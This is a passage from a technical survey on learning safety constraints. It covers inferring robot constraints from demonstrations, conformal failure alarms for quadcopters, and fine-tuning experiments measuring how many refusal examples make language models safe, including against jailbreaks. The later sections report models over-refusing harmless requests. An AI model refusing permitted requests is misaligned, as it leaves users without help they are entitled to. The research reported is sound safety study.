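Statistical versions of the inference have the same problem. In 2019 Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed choosing the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely, on the assumption that people take better paths more often but not always. Forbidding a path removes it from the options and so makes the remaining paths more probable. If the forbidden paths had a combined probability $q$, the likelihood of $n$ independent demonstrations that avoid them rises by a factor of

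$$(1-q)^{-n}$$

Suppose the demonstrator would take a certain shortcut 80% of the time if it were allowed. If five demonstrations all avoid it, forbidding the shortcut makes those demonstrations 3,125 times as likely. Forbidding a route the demonstrator would take 1% of the time makes them only 1.05 times as likely. The method therefore distinguishes strong evidence from weak. But forbidding something the demonstrations avoid never makes them less likely, so the learner needs some rule besides likelihood for when to stop. Kim and colleagues count this method among those that often forbid too much.

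### One constraint shared by many tasks

To avoid inferring constraints that are too broad, Kim and colleagues pool demonstrations of different tasks that share a constraint. Recordings of people making toast may never show anybody near the dishwasher, so a constraint that forbids the whole area would fit them. Adding recordings of people washing up would rule out that constraint.

Their method, multi-task inverse constraint learning, is a contest between a constraint and a set of policies (rules for choosing actions). Let $J(\pi, f)$ be the total of $f$ that policy $\pi$ collects in an average run. For each task $k$ of $K$, the reward $r_k$ is known and $e_k$ is the expert's policy. The method solves

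$$\max_{c} \; \min_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K} \; \max_{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K \geq 0} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \big[ J(e_k, r_k) - J(\pi_k, r_k) \big] + \lambda_k \big[ J(\pi_k, c) - J(e_k, c) \big] \Big)$$

where $c$ is the candidate constraint and $\lambda_k$ is the weight of its penalty in task $k$. The first bracket is the extra reward that the expert earns, and the second is the extra cost that the learner's policy incurs under the candidate constraint. In practice the algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows. Then it picks the constraint that penalises those policies most heavily relative to the experts, over all tasks together. A constraint that forbids something an expert did in any task also penalises that expert, so it scores badly.

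The clearest example is a simulated maze in which a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty for every step inside one. The maze had ten goals, with two starting positions for each. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on the pooled data recovered roughly the right walls, and the resulting policies matched the experts in reward and constraint violations. The experts had demonstrated these same ten tasks, so the result does not show how well the learned constraint would work on a new one.

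One task can be enough when the constraint is simpler. Kim and colleagues gave the learner 20 expert runs in which the same kind of robot either kept below a speed limit or stayed on one side of a line. After ten rounds, the learned limits were within 0.006 of the true ones. The researchers had specified which quantity mattered and that the constraint was a linear function of it, much as in the slope test.

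Kim and colleagues also compared their method with a version of Chou and colleagues' 2018 approach, which misestimated the limits by about 0.25 to 0.31. On the position task, the resulting policy's total violation cost was 1,958 higher than the expert's, whereas the new method's was 134 lower than the expert's. These costs are summed over a run, so they do not give the share of steps in violation. The comparison is not quite fair to the older approach, because Kim and colleagues had to replace its hit-and-run sampling with a search over policies. Sampling was impractical with more than 1,000 steps per run and about 30 dimensions per state.

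Kim and colleagues' sufficient condition for identifying the constraint everywhere requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 400 for a 10×10 grid with four possible moves. Each expert must also be giving up reward because of the constraint. A weaker guarantee covers average performance on new tasks from the same source. The number of tasks it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the inverse square of the tolerated error, like the bound for noisy labels in the previous section. Neither result covers how many recordings each task needs.

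### When the demonstrators' goals are unknown

Both approaches require knowing what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, which is often unrealistic. Drivers differ in which way they want to turn and whether they prefer speed or comfort, and the recordings don't include these preferences. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* by inferring only which behaviour must be safe if the demonstrations are.

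One method describes each demonstrated policy by its average totals of certain features, such as speeding or time spent too close to another car. It assumes that the true constraint limits weighted sums of these totals, with unknown weights. Suppose one safe driver averages 10 units of speeding and 2 of tailgating, and another averages 2 and 10. A policy that averages 6 and 6 must also be safe, whatever the weights, because its weighted sums are the averages of the two drivers' sums, which are within the limits. The same is true of every mixture of the demonstrations, and these mixtures form a convex set (one that contains every point on the line between any two of its points).

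The guarantee depends on features that measure the harm. Suppose one driver passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right. If sideways position were the only feature, driving straight into the tree would have the same average position as choosing between the two safe routes by coin toss. A feature that counts crashes distinguishes the crash from the safe routes, and Lindner and colleagues included one in their driving tests.

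This safe set cannot be made larger without further assumptions, because a policy outside it might violate some constraint that all the demonstrators obeyed. In a sense, the method takes the extreme approach of forbidding whatever nobody demonstrated, but applies it to average features instead of individual states. Kim and colleagues object that the learner can therefore only repeat mixtures of demonstrated behaviour and may do very badly on a new task.

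Lindner and colleagues' experiments partly support this objection. In simulated grid worlds, their method got the same results as picking the best demonstrated policy for each new goal, as long as the environment stayed the same. But in a driving simulation, it did much better than a system that could only choose among the demonstrated policies when the task was to go straight through a junction after seeing only left and right turns. It drove safely, and it stayed safe when the researchers replaced the defensive drivers around it with aggressive ones.

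The program needed about 200 demonstrations to get good results. With fewer, it often found no way to drive within the small safe set, so the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward. Too little data therefore led to false alarms rather than missed violations. The competing methods, which learned a penalty instead of a firm limit, usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

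The convergence theorem requires far more demonstrations than the experiments used. If demonstrators are perfectly optimal and the true safe set has 20 corners, it requires about 2,400 demonstrations for 95% confidence that the learner loses no reward by not knowing the constraint. This number is an upper bound. The safety guarantee holds from the first demonstration, provided that the learner knows the demonstrated averages exactly.

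### States from which there is no way back

Even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner may infer a different rule from the one the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a driver who must not hit a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit the tree. The paper argues that the learner instead recovers the backward reachable tube, which also contains every state from which a collision is unavoidable. For example, a car that cannot swerve, travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from the tree, it is outside the failure set but inside the tube.

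A safe driver never enters the tube, because every course from inside it leads to the tree. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the driver's rule is to avoid the tree or to avoid the whole tube. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal learner will forbid the whole tube if the demonstrations cover every state outside it.

They tested this on a simulated car with a circular obstacle, using the multi-task method and about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. One version of the car had strong control over its speed and turning, and the other was sluggish. In both cases the learned constraint resembled the tube computed from the true obstacle. The sluggish car's forbidden region was larger, although the obstacle was the same. Most earlier experiments used agile robots, whose tube is almost identical to the failure set, which may be why the difference had gone unnoticed.

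For the robot that gave the demonstrations, learning the tube is useful, because it warns of danger while there is still time to act. Problems arise when engineers transfer the constraint to a different robot. If a sluggish robot gave the demonstrations, an agile one will stay out of places from which it could easily have escaped. A sluggish robot that inherits a constraint from a moderately agile one is also too cautious, because it adds its own stopping distance to the other robot's. The transfer works best from a very agile robot, since its constraint is nearly the true failure set and the new robot can work out its own margin. (It does have to plan ahead with its own dynamics. If it checked only its current state, it would brake too late.)

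In theory these transfers cause false alarms but not missed violations, because every robot's tube contains the whole failure set. But the inherited constraint sometimes leaves the new robot with no permitted way to do its task. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids, but they did not test this.

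In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used a learned constraint to train a safety filter. The filter changes a controller's commands as little as possible when those commands would lead into the unsafe set. Yang and Sibai compared it with a filter trained on the true safety labels.

| Simulated task | Demonstrations | Collision rate, learned constraint | Collision rate, true labels |
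|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| Car avoiding a square | 100 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 60 | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The quadrotor's result is partly due to a computational shortcut. Without the shortcut, its collision rate fell to 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels. Two older methods, which infer whether a state is unsafe from its distance to the demonstrated states, had collision rates of 65.7% and 75%.

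The simple robot's learned constraint correctly covered the obstacle, but it also forbade distant open areas absent from the demonstrations. Yang and Sibai found that performance depended heavily on the threshold score above which the filter treated a state as unsafe. They used thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6 for different tasks. Choosing a good threshold for a real robot would require an independent way to detect violations, which safe demonstrations don't provide.

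### Learning from imagined violations

Many of these methods let the learner try out policies in a simulator, where violations do no harm. Without a simulator, it would have to try them on the real robot or use old recordings that include violations. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), Zhang, Chou and Chiu learn the constraint without trying out policies. They train a model of the robot's motion on the safe demonstrations and use it to generate actions the expert could have taken instead.

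The program picks a moment in a demonstration and generates 64 variations of the expert's next 24 actions. The motion model predicts where each variation would lead. If a variation would receive more reward than the expert's actions, including an estimate of later rewards, the program treats it as a violation and trains a neural network to mark its states as forbidden. The inference is the same as in the tile example, but a learned model replaces the known dynamics.

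A second part of the training uses the demonstrations themselves. On an optimal path, no small permitted change can raise the reward. If going slightly faster would raise the reward and the robot's motors would allow it, a constraint must have kept the expert from speeding up.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from possibly unsafe recordings. Robots that planned with ICSDICE's constraint spent 14% to 21% of time steps in forbidden areas, and the new method reduced this to between 4% and 9%. Even robots that planned with the true map spent up to 6% of time steps in forbidden areas, because they cut corners while following their routes.

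The researchers also tested five simulated walking and running tasks, with about 50 expert runs for each. Violations per 1,000 steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 on the task that improved most, and from 83.0 to 54.3 on the one that improved least. The phrase "without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. The researchers still trained the final policies on 200,000 steps of behaviour that might include violations, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

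When the researchers supplied the form of the constraint, one expert run was enough to estimate its single unknown number. The estimate was exact for a quadcopter and nearly exact for a running robot (−2.98 instead of −3). For a four-legged robot that had to stay above −3 on one axis, the learned limit was −2.05, which wrongly excluded the allowed range between −3 and −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the assumption of optimality less well.

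### Imperfect demonstrators

The inference is fragile because it treats every unexplained detour as evidence of a constraint. In the tile example, the demonstrator took six moves where four would have done. If people sometimes take routes up to 50% longer than necessary, the best safe route might take only four moves. The straight route may then be safe, so the learner can conclude nothing about B. If people's routes are at most 20% too long, the best safe route takes at least five moves, and the inference still works.

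An unnecessary detour can also leave the integer program with no solution. This happens when the detour implies that some cell on a more efficient path is forbidden, but other demonstrations show that every cell on that path is safe. In their 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues relax the program to find a constraint that rules out as many of the more efficient paths as possible, rather than all of them. The relaxed program has a solution, but it can correct only mistakes that other demonstrations expose.

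Kim and colleagues tested imperfect experts by adding random noise to their actions. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy was as safe as the expert and got more reward. This is a mild test, because random noise pushes the robot in all directions and partly averages out over many runs. If every demonstrator habitually keeps an extra metre from the wall because it feels comfortable, more demonstrations will only make the learner more confident that the extra metre is forbidden.

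The learner also has to know the reward accurately. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, and violations on one running task rose from 54.3 to 133.5 per 1,000 steps. Violations fell to 51.1 when the approximation also had to match how the true reward responds to small changes in behaviour. That correction requires the true reward, so it does not help when nobody can specify it.

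All the results above come from simulations, and in nearly all of them a program that already had the true constraint produced the demonstrations. Yang and Sibai's simulated experts used the same basic controller that the learner assumed. Such tests show whether an algorithm can recover a constraint from a demonstrator that fits its assumptions, but not whether ordinary people's demonstrations contain enough information to infer one.

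In a driving test in Chou and colleagues' 2018 paper, people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. To allow for imperfect steering, the researchers treated a path as certainly unsafe only if it scored more than 10% better than the human's on the task's objective. They assigned a probability to paths with smaller improvements, so a path that scored 5% better had a 50% chance of being unsafe. The program located the obstacles approximately, but with a larger error than in any of the paper's other experiments.

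## Robot experiments that use a few labels of unsafe behaviour

Unlike a safe demonstration, a stop label marks a forbidden state directly, so the learner does not need to know anyone's goal.

Feldman and colleagues used such labels to build a warning system for quadcopters. The system stores the state in which each halted run ended (the quadcopter's position, orientation and velocity) and sounds an alarm when a later run comes within a set distance of one of these states. This distance is hard to choose, because a distance that is too small misses new failures and one that is too large sets off the alarm all the time. Feldman and colleagues chose the distance with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the share of missed failures without assuming anything about where failures tend to happen.

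### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a person has halted 25 failing runs, and a 26th failure occurs later. Each failure has a score, which can be any number calculated from its state. If all 26 failures come independently from the same source, the last one's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 26th. It therefore has a 21/26 chance, or about 81%, of being among the 21 smallest, which means it is no larger than the 21st smallest of the first 25.

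With $N$ recorded failures, let $s_{(k)}$ be the $k$th smallest of their scores. Then

$$\Pr(s_{N+1} \leq s_{(k)}) \geq \frac{k}{N+1}$$

An engineer who wants to miss at most a share $\epsilon$ of failures chooses

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This works for any score, but with a poor one the limit is so loose that many safe states fall within it too.

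### From 25 failures to an alarm radius

The simplest version of the warning system uses distance as its score. For each recorded failure, the program measures the distance to the nearest other recorded failure. It uses the $k$th smallest of these $N$ distances as the alarm radius. During later runs, the alarm sounds whenever the quadcopter comes within that radius of any recorded failure.

With 25 failures and a target miss rate of 20%, $k$ is $26 \times 0.8 = 20.8$ rounded up to 21. If the 21st smallest distance is 0.6 metres (ignoring orientation and velocity), the alarm region is 25 overlapping balls of radius 0.6 metres. On average, it contains between 80% and 88% of future failures.

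The program uses the same 25 failures to place the balls and to set their size. Many applications of conformal prediction set aside separate data for calibration, but with only 25 failures there is little to spare. Strictly, the ranking argument requires the new failure to be among the possible neighbours when the program measures the old distances. An extra neighbour can only shorten a distance, so leaving it out makes the radius the same or larger, which can add false alarms but not missed violations.

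The largest available value of $k$ is 25, which guarantees that the region contains at least 25/26 of future failures on average, so no choice of radius can guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or 3.8%. Guaranteeing 1% requires 99 failures, and 0.1% requires 999. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, had already used as few as $1/\epsilon$ data points to tune warning systems for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects, whereas Feldman and colleagues use the labels to learn the alarm region itself.

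This guarantee avoids one weakness of the general sample-size bounds, which a rule can satisfy while missing every rare violation. The percentage here is a share of failures only, so a large number of safe runs cannot hide missed failures. But the guarantee is an average over all the sets of 25 failures that a person might have collected, and a particular set can do worse. With the simpler version of conformal prediction, which uses separate calibration data, and a target miss rate of 20%, about one set in eleven would give a true miss rate above 30%. In simulations, Feldman and colleagues found that the share of failures covered usually stayed near its target with 30 failures, and closer with 60 or 120.

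The alarm also counts as successful if it first sounds in the state where the person would have halted the run, which may be too late to act. To leave time to react, the person has to halt runs early or mark a state several steps before the failure.

### Tests on simulated quadcopters

In the first test, a simulated quadcopter flew to the middle of a room containing four obstacles that its controller did not know about. The simulator ended a run when the quadcopter hit an obstacle, so nobody had to judge what was unsafe. The original controller crashed in 52% of runs. Feldman and colleagues collected 25 crashes, set the target miss rate to 20% and monitored 50 new runs, none of which ended in a collision.

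The guarantee would have allowed about five crashes without warning in those 50 runs (20% of 52%). If about 26 of the runs would otherwise have crashed, a result of zero suggests that this system missed fewer than about 11% of failures. It may have beaten its target because a quadcopter passes through many states on its way to an obstacle, and any of them can set off the alarm. But the result alone is weak evidence of how useful the system is, because an alarm that stopped every run would also have prevented every collision.

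Feldman and colleagues therefore measured false alarms separately. They repeated the process with 20 new sets of 25 failures and tested each system on 500 runs. They compared three scores, which were the distance to the nearest failure, the distance to the nearest safe state, and the difference between the squares of those distances. All three kept the miss rate within its limit, as the theory predicts, but the difference score raised the fewest false alarms. The score based only on safe states did badly because a harmless run from a new starting point could be far from every recorded run.

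They also trained standard classifiers on the same data. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) did about as well once the researchers gave safe and unsafe examples equal total weight. Neural networks and support vector machines did worse. To calibrate these classifiers, the researchers had to hold back 10 of the 25 failures, so the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%.

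In another test, a neural network used camera images to steer a simulated quadcopter towards a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 recorded runs and halted 45 that they judged unlikely to pass through it. The team split the runs at random 20 times, each time training the system on 30 halted and 100 safe runs and testing it on the rest.

Comparing raw images pixel by pixel measures similarity poorly, so the team first converted each image into a shorter list of numbers. The average miss rate stayed within its limit for every conversion they tried. Simple statistical compression, fitted to the 100 safe runs, raised fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image model, apparently because CLIP's features captured the relevant distinction less well. The test covered only one room and one person's idea of a bad approach.

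### Changing the robot's behaviour

Making the robot avoid the alarm region can invalidate the guarantee, because a controller that steers around the region will fail only outside it. When Feldman and colleagues made the controller treat the region as an obstacle, the quadcopter still crashed in 32% of 50 simulated runs. The crashes were often at the corners of the real obstacles, because the region had not covered those corners.

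Their own solution lets the original controller fly the quadcopter until its planned path enters the alarm region. The quadcopter then follows the nearest recorded safe run for a while before returning to its original task. This reduced the collision rate from 52% to 14%. With a target miss rate of 10%, about 5% of runs should have crashed if every alarm had led to a safe recovery, so some recoveries may have failed. In a larger test with 20 new sets of labels, the crash rate roughly matched this calculation.

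The team then flew a real quadcopter. One researcher watched 100 simulated flights and halted 52, for reasons such as the quadcopter passing too close to a table or going through a ladder instead of around it. The team chose a miss rate of 9.6%, aiming for about 5% unsafe flights after the modification. They made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. The quadcopter flew higher over the table, went around the ladder and no longer got stuck near the gate. Videos from Feldman and colleagues show that in some flights no warning occurred and the original controller flew the whole way.

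These flights show that labels from a simulator can change a real robot's behaviour in the intended direction. There were too few flights to confirm the 5% target, since even 30 flights without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. The flights were also compared with simulated flights of the original controller, not real ones.

### Failures that the guarantee does not cover

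The guarantee assumes that future failures come from the same source as the recorded ones. A new controller, a rearranged room or different starting positions can all break this assumption. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new sources of failure give to any set of states. The miss rate is then at most

$$\epsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}(2d - d^2)$$

Suppose the alarm is meant to miss at most 5% of failures, and a fifth of future failures are of a kind that nobody recorded. The alarm may miss all of these and 5% of the others, or 24% in total. The formula gives a higher limit, about 40%, because it has to allow for any kind of change.

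Feldman and colleagues tested such changes by varying where the quadcopter started, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. When the 25 recorded crashes came from both sides of the room, even if one side supplied only a quarter of them, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often the quadcopter later flew on each side. When all the recorded crashes came from one side, leaving no examples of the other kind of failure, the miss rate rose steeply as crashes on the other side became more common.

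Even if nothing changes, the misses may not be spread evenly across types of failure. A system with a 20% miss rate could detect every flight that comes too close to the table and miss every flight under the ladder, as long as flights under the ladder make up no more than a fifth of failures. The guarantee also gives equal weight to a scratched propeller and an injured bystander.

It does not limit false alarms at all. Their number depends on how well the chosen distance separates safe states from unsafe ones, and lowering the target miss rate can only enlarge the alarm region. (The method also assumes one fixed idea of what is unsafe, which two labellers may not share.)

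### Using labels to filter training data

Labels can also help remove unsafe runs from the recordings that a robot learns from. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) starts with a large collection of safe and unsafe runs, where a run counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. For each task, the program learns a safety score from 1,000 pairs of short clips, labelled only with which clip is safer. It ranks all the runs by this score, then obtains yes-or-no safety labels for 200 randomly chosen runs.

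The program first examines the 15% of runs with the best scores. If few enough of the labelled runs among them are unsafe, it certifies that at most 25% of this selection is unsafe. It then tries larger and larger selections until one fails the test, and the robot learns to copy the runs in the last selection that passed. If the first selection fails, the program certifies nothing and uses a cautious estimate of how many runs to keep.

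The chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%. About 30 of the 200 labels fall in the top 15%, and the selection passes if at most about four of those 30 runs are unsafe. With 50 labels, seven or eight do, and even if none of those runs are unsafe, the evidence is barely enough to certify the selection. The table shows how often the program issued a certificate when Haroon and Fleming repeatedly drew new samples of labels for six simulated tasks.

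| Task | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels | Labels for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 14% | 36% | 73% | 94% | 140 |
| Walker2d | 14% | 27% | 48% | 77% | 203 |
| CarGoal1 | 9% | 18% | 31% | 67% | 318 |
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 13% | 18% | 38% | 501 |
| Swimmer | 5% | 10% | 8% | 14% | over 3,200 |
| Hopper | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |

The differences depend mainly on how clean a selection the score can produce. In PointGoal1, the cleanest selection was about 12% unsafe, well below the limit. In Swimmer, it was about 24% unsafe, so showing that it met the limit would take a very large sample. In Hopper, no selection met the limit, and more labels could not change that.

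The number of labels mattered much less for the behaviour of the trained robots. With 200 labels, they kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, although the program issued certificates for only four. Robots that copied every run did so on two. Haroon and Fleming also trained a filter on the yes-or-no labels alone, without clip comparisons. With 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, the robots stayed within budget on 11, 12, 11 and 13 tasks respectively. Fifty labels were almost as good as 400 by this measure, but the set of successful tasks changed between samples. Training the filter used all the labels, so none were left to check which tasks had failed.

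A certificate describes the training data and does not guarantee that the robot will be safe. In Swimmer, a robot trained on a selection with only 14.5% unsafe runs had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Robots that copied only runs within budget still exceeded it on three of 20 tasks.

Certificates are also unreliable on tasks that rarely receive one. On the Ant task, 25 of 6,000 samples led to a certificate, and all 25 were wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often the program issues a wrong certificate, not what share of its certificates are wrong. All these tests took their labels from the benchmark's cost function, so they do not show what happens when people mislabel runs.

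### Learning from the direction of a correction

In earlier work, people corrected the robot while it was moving. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, used only the direction of each correction, such as "up" or "left", not its size. They assumed that a correction usually comes before the robot becomes unsafe and, on average, moves it towards a better balance of safety and progress.

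The constraint in this method is a weighted sum of features that the engineer supplies, and the robot learns the weights. It starts with a wide range of possible weights and acts on values near the centre of that range. After each correction, the algorithm discards the weights that conflict with it. With $r$ unknown weights, a correction removes at least $1/r$ of the remaining volume, which is half for two weights but only 5% for twenty. On a simulated pendulum with two weights, the method needed about 12 simulated corrections, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240.

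Fifteen people then tried it on three tasks. In successful trials, they gave an average of 15.7 corrections to guide a simulated drone through a gate, 16.5 to guide a simulated robot arm through a slot, and 6.88 to teach a real arm to pour water into a sink as it moved. They succeeded in 89.3%, 89.3% and 84% of trials respectively. In the two simulated tasks, trials that needed more than 25 corrections counted as failures, so the averages exclude them. Success in the pouring task meant getting more than 50 grams of water into the sink, so it measured whether the arm did its job as well as whether it was safe.

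Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure, because a single one can permanently eliminate the right weights. If the right weights were never in the initial range, the estimate drifts towards the edge of that range, so Xie and colleagues can detect this problem. But no such signal appears when people never correct part of the behaviour. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone near the gate's top edge. The learned constraint matched that edge and ignored the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate.

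### What failures and safe runs each contribute

Conformal prediction can limit how often an alarm misses violations if engineers calibrate it on failures, or how often it sounds falsely if they calibrate it on safe runs. An alarm that never sounds would satisfy the limit on false alarms.

Many failure detectors use safe runs because these are easy to collect. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector calibrated on successful runs to limit how often it flags a successful run as a failure. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does much the same for two-armed robots, but cautions that the guaranteed limit on false alarms does not strictly hold once hardware wears, sensors drift or operators change their behaviour. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also uses only normal runs, and treats its error level as approximate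 because it omits the small-sample correction that replaces $N$ with $N+1$.

Safe demonstrations point to forbidden shortcuts, whereas failure labels can also reveal dangers that offer no shortcut, such as juggling plates. However, someone must see the robot do something unsafe before they can label it.

In Feldman and colleagues' comparison, the best alarm used both safe runs and failures. The safe runs helped shape the region, and the failures set its threshold, even for the score that measured only distance to safe states. But failures become harder to collect as robots improve. At a crash rate of 1%, collecting 25 failures would take about 2,500 runs.

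## Fine-tuning experiments on how many examples teach refusal

Unlike robot failures, harmful requests to a chatbot are easy to collect, because researchers can type them into a test model without hurting anyone. They can therefore train copies of the same language model on different numbers of refusals and compare the results.

Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples make a large difference. They trained copies of LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples for all but one copy. They then gave each copy harmful instructions, such as a request for ways to make money while breaking the law, and used a second model to score the replies. They also read the first 50 replies that the copy without safety examples gave to one set of malicious instructions, and found 44 unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and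 had fallen substantially by 500 to 1,000. Two other models followed a similar pattern, and scores on general tests barely changed.

With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model over-refused on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few harmless requests that look harmful. Some of the training replies may also have contributed. When Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) sorted the same safety examples with an automatic classifier for *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, some turned out to be refusals of harmless instructions, such as a request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky.

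### What each extra example adds

Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B, drawing ten random samples of safety examples at each size. The table shows the average harm score (from 0 for harmless to 4 for severe) and the share of unsafe replies to requests that used tricks to get past a refusal.

| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Average harm score | Unsafe replies to trick requests |
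|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% |

The first 250 examples cut the share of unsafe replies by about 44 percentage points, and the next 750 cut it by only seven more. The model also refused more harmless requests as the number of examples grew. Beyond a few hundred examples of this kind, the model gains little safety and becomes less useful.

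Choosing better examples helped most when there were few of them. Pham and colleagues tried using only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the categories of harm. With 150 of these, 20.4% of replies were unsafe, compared with 27.4% for 150 random examples. Matching that result with random examples would have taken about 200, based on interpolation between the random samples. With 1,000 examples, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

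The form of the examples matters as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues turned questions such as "How do I break into a house?" into instructions. When they trained the model on the original questions, it complied with harmful instructions more often than when they trained it on the instructions, even though the topics were the same. An equal mix of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. The first section described a similar failure, a gap between opinions and behaviour, which appeared however many safety examples the models had seen.

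Bianchi and colleagues were following an earlier, broader claim about small datasets. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples refused some or all of a toxic or malicious request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. With only ten such prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The result also doesn't show how much the 13 refusals contributed, because there was no matching model trained without them.

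### Plain and disguised requests

The number of examples needed to teach refusal depends on how directly people make harmful requests. A jailbreak is a request designed to get past a model's refusals, for example by presenting a harmful question as part of a story. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested plain requests and jailbreaks separately in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They took a Llama 3.1 model without safety training and fine-tuned copies of it on two existing datasets, using either the full set or 2,400 random examples. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies on two benchmarks, S-Eval and SALAD-Bench.

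| Training examples | Plain, S-Eval | Plain, SALAD-Bench | Disguised, S-Eval | Disguised, SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 from TRIDENT-Edge | 1.8 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| All 19,000 from TRIDENT-Edge | 1.5 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 2,400 from WildJailbreak | 19.8 | 5.9 | 32.1 | 33.1 |
| All 262,000 from WildJailbreak | 14.3 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 14.9 |

For TRIDENT-Edge, the random sample of 2,400 examples nearly matched the full 19,000, and on plain requests the difference was at most 0.3 percentage points. For WildJailbreak, which contains many disguise tactics taken from real conversations, the full set more than halved the failures on SALAD-Bench's disguised requests. A small random sample probably leaves out many of these tactics.

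The pattern changed when Li and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3.5-9B. The full WildJailbreak set did slightly better than its sample on one benchmark of disguised requests and slightly worse on the other. The full TRIDENT-Edge set now had a clear advantage, reducing unsafe replies to SALAD-Bench's disguised requests from 6.8% to 2.3%. More data can therefore still help with disguised requests, but how much it helps depends on the model and the dataset.

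These figures also make TRIDENT-Edge look better than it is. The Llama model trained on 2,400 of its examples refused an average of 52% of harmless requests across five over-refusal benchmarks. With the full WildJailbreak set, which includes harmless examples, the average was 29%.

A low average failure rate can also hide a kind of request on which the model nearly always fails. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, try to prevent this by setting a limit for every training example. The model must give a refusal at least a minimum probability on each harmful request, and at most a maximum probability on each harmless one. Each example has its own training weight, which grows as long as the model violates that example's limit. The method can relax a limit, with a penalty, because some limits conflict or come from mislabelled examples. In tests on small language models,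 this reduced the worst violations. However, the method cannot set a limit for a kind of request that is missing from the training set.

### Choosing examples that cover more kinds of harm

Li and colleagues built a dataset, Less is Safer, to cover as many kinds of risk as possible with 2,400 examples. To measure coverage, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as biological weapons or legal loopholes. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often in harmful requests than in general instructions.

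The selection program then picks one request at a time. At each step it chooses

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \frac{\text{safety-related features in } x \text{ that no chosen request has}}{\text{number of words in } x}$$

Suppose one request asks in 17 words how to hide corporate fraud and avoid prosecution, and another, 212 words long, is about justifying violent protest. The program picks the short one first because it activates features for fraud, legal loopholes and accountability, while the long one mostly repeats a single theme. If the program didn't divide by length, it would favour long requests, because they activate more features.

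Li and colleagues tested the selection method by choosing 1,200 examples from another dataset in several ways and training a copy of the Llama model on each selection. The table again shows the percentage of unsafe replies.

| How the program chose 1,200 examples | Plain, S-Eval | Plain, SALAD-Bench | Disguised, S-Eval | Disguised, SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.0 | 3.5 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
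| Most new features | 9.3 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 11.8 |
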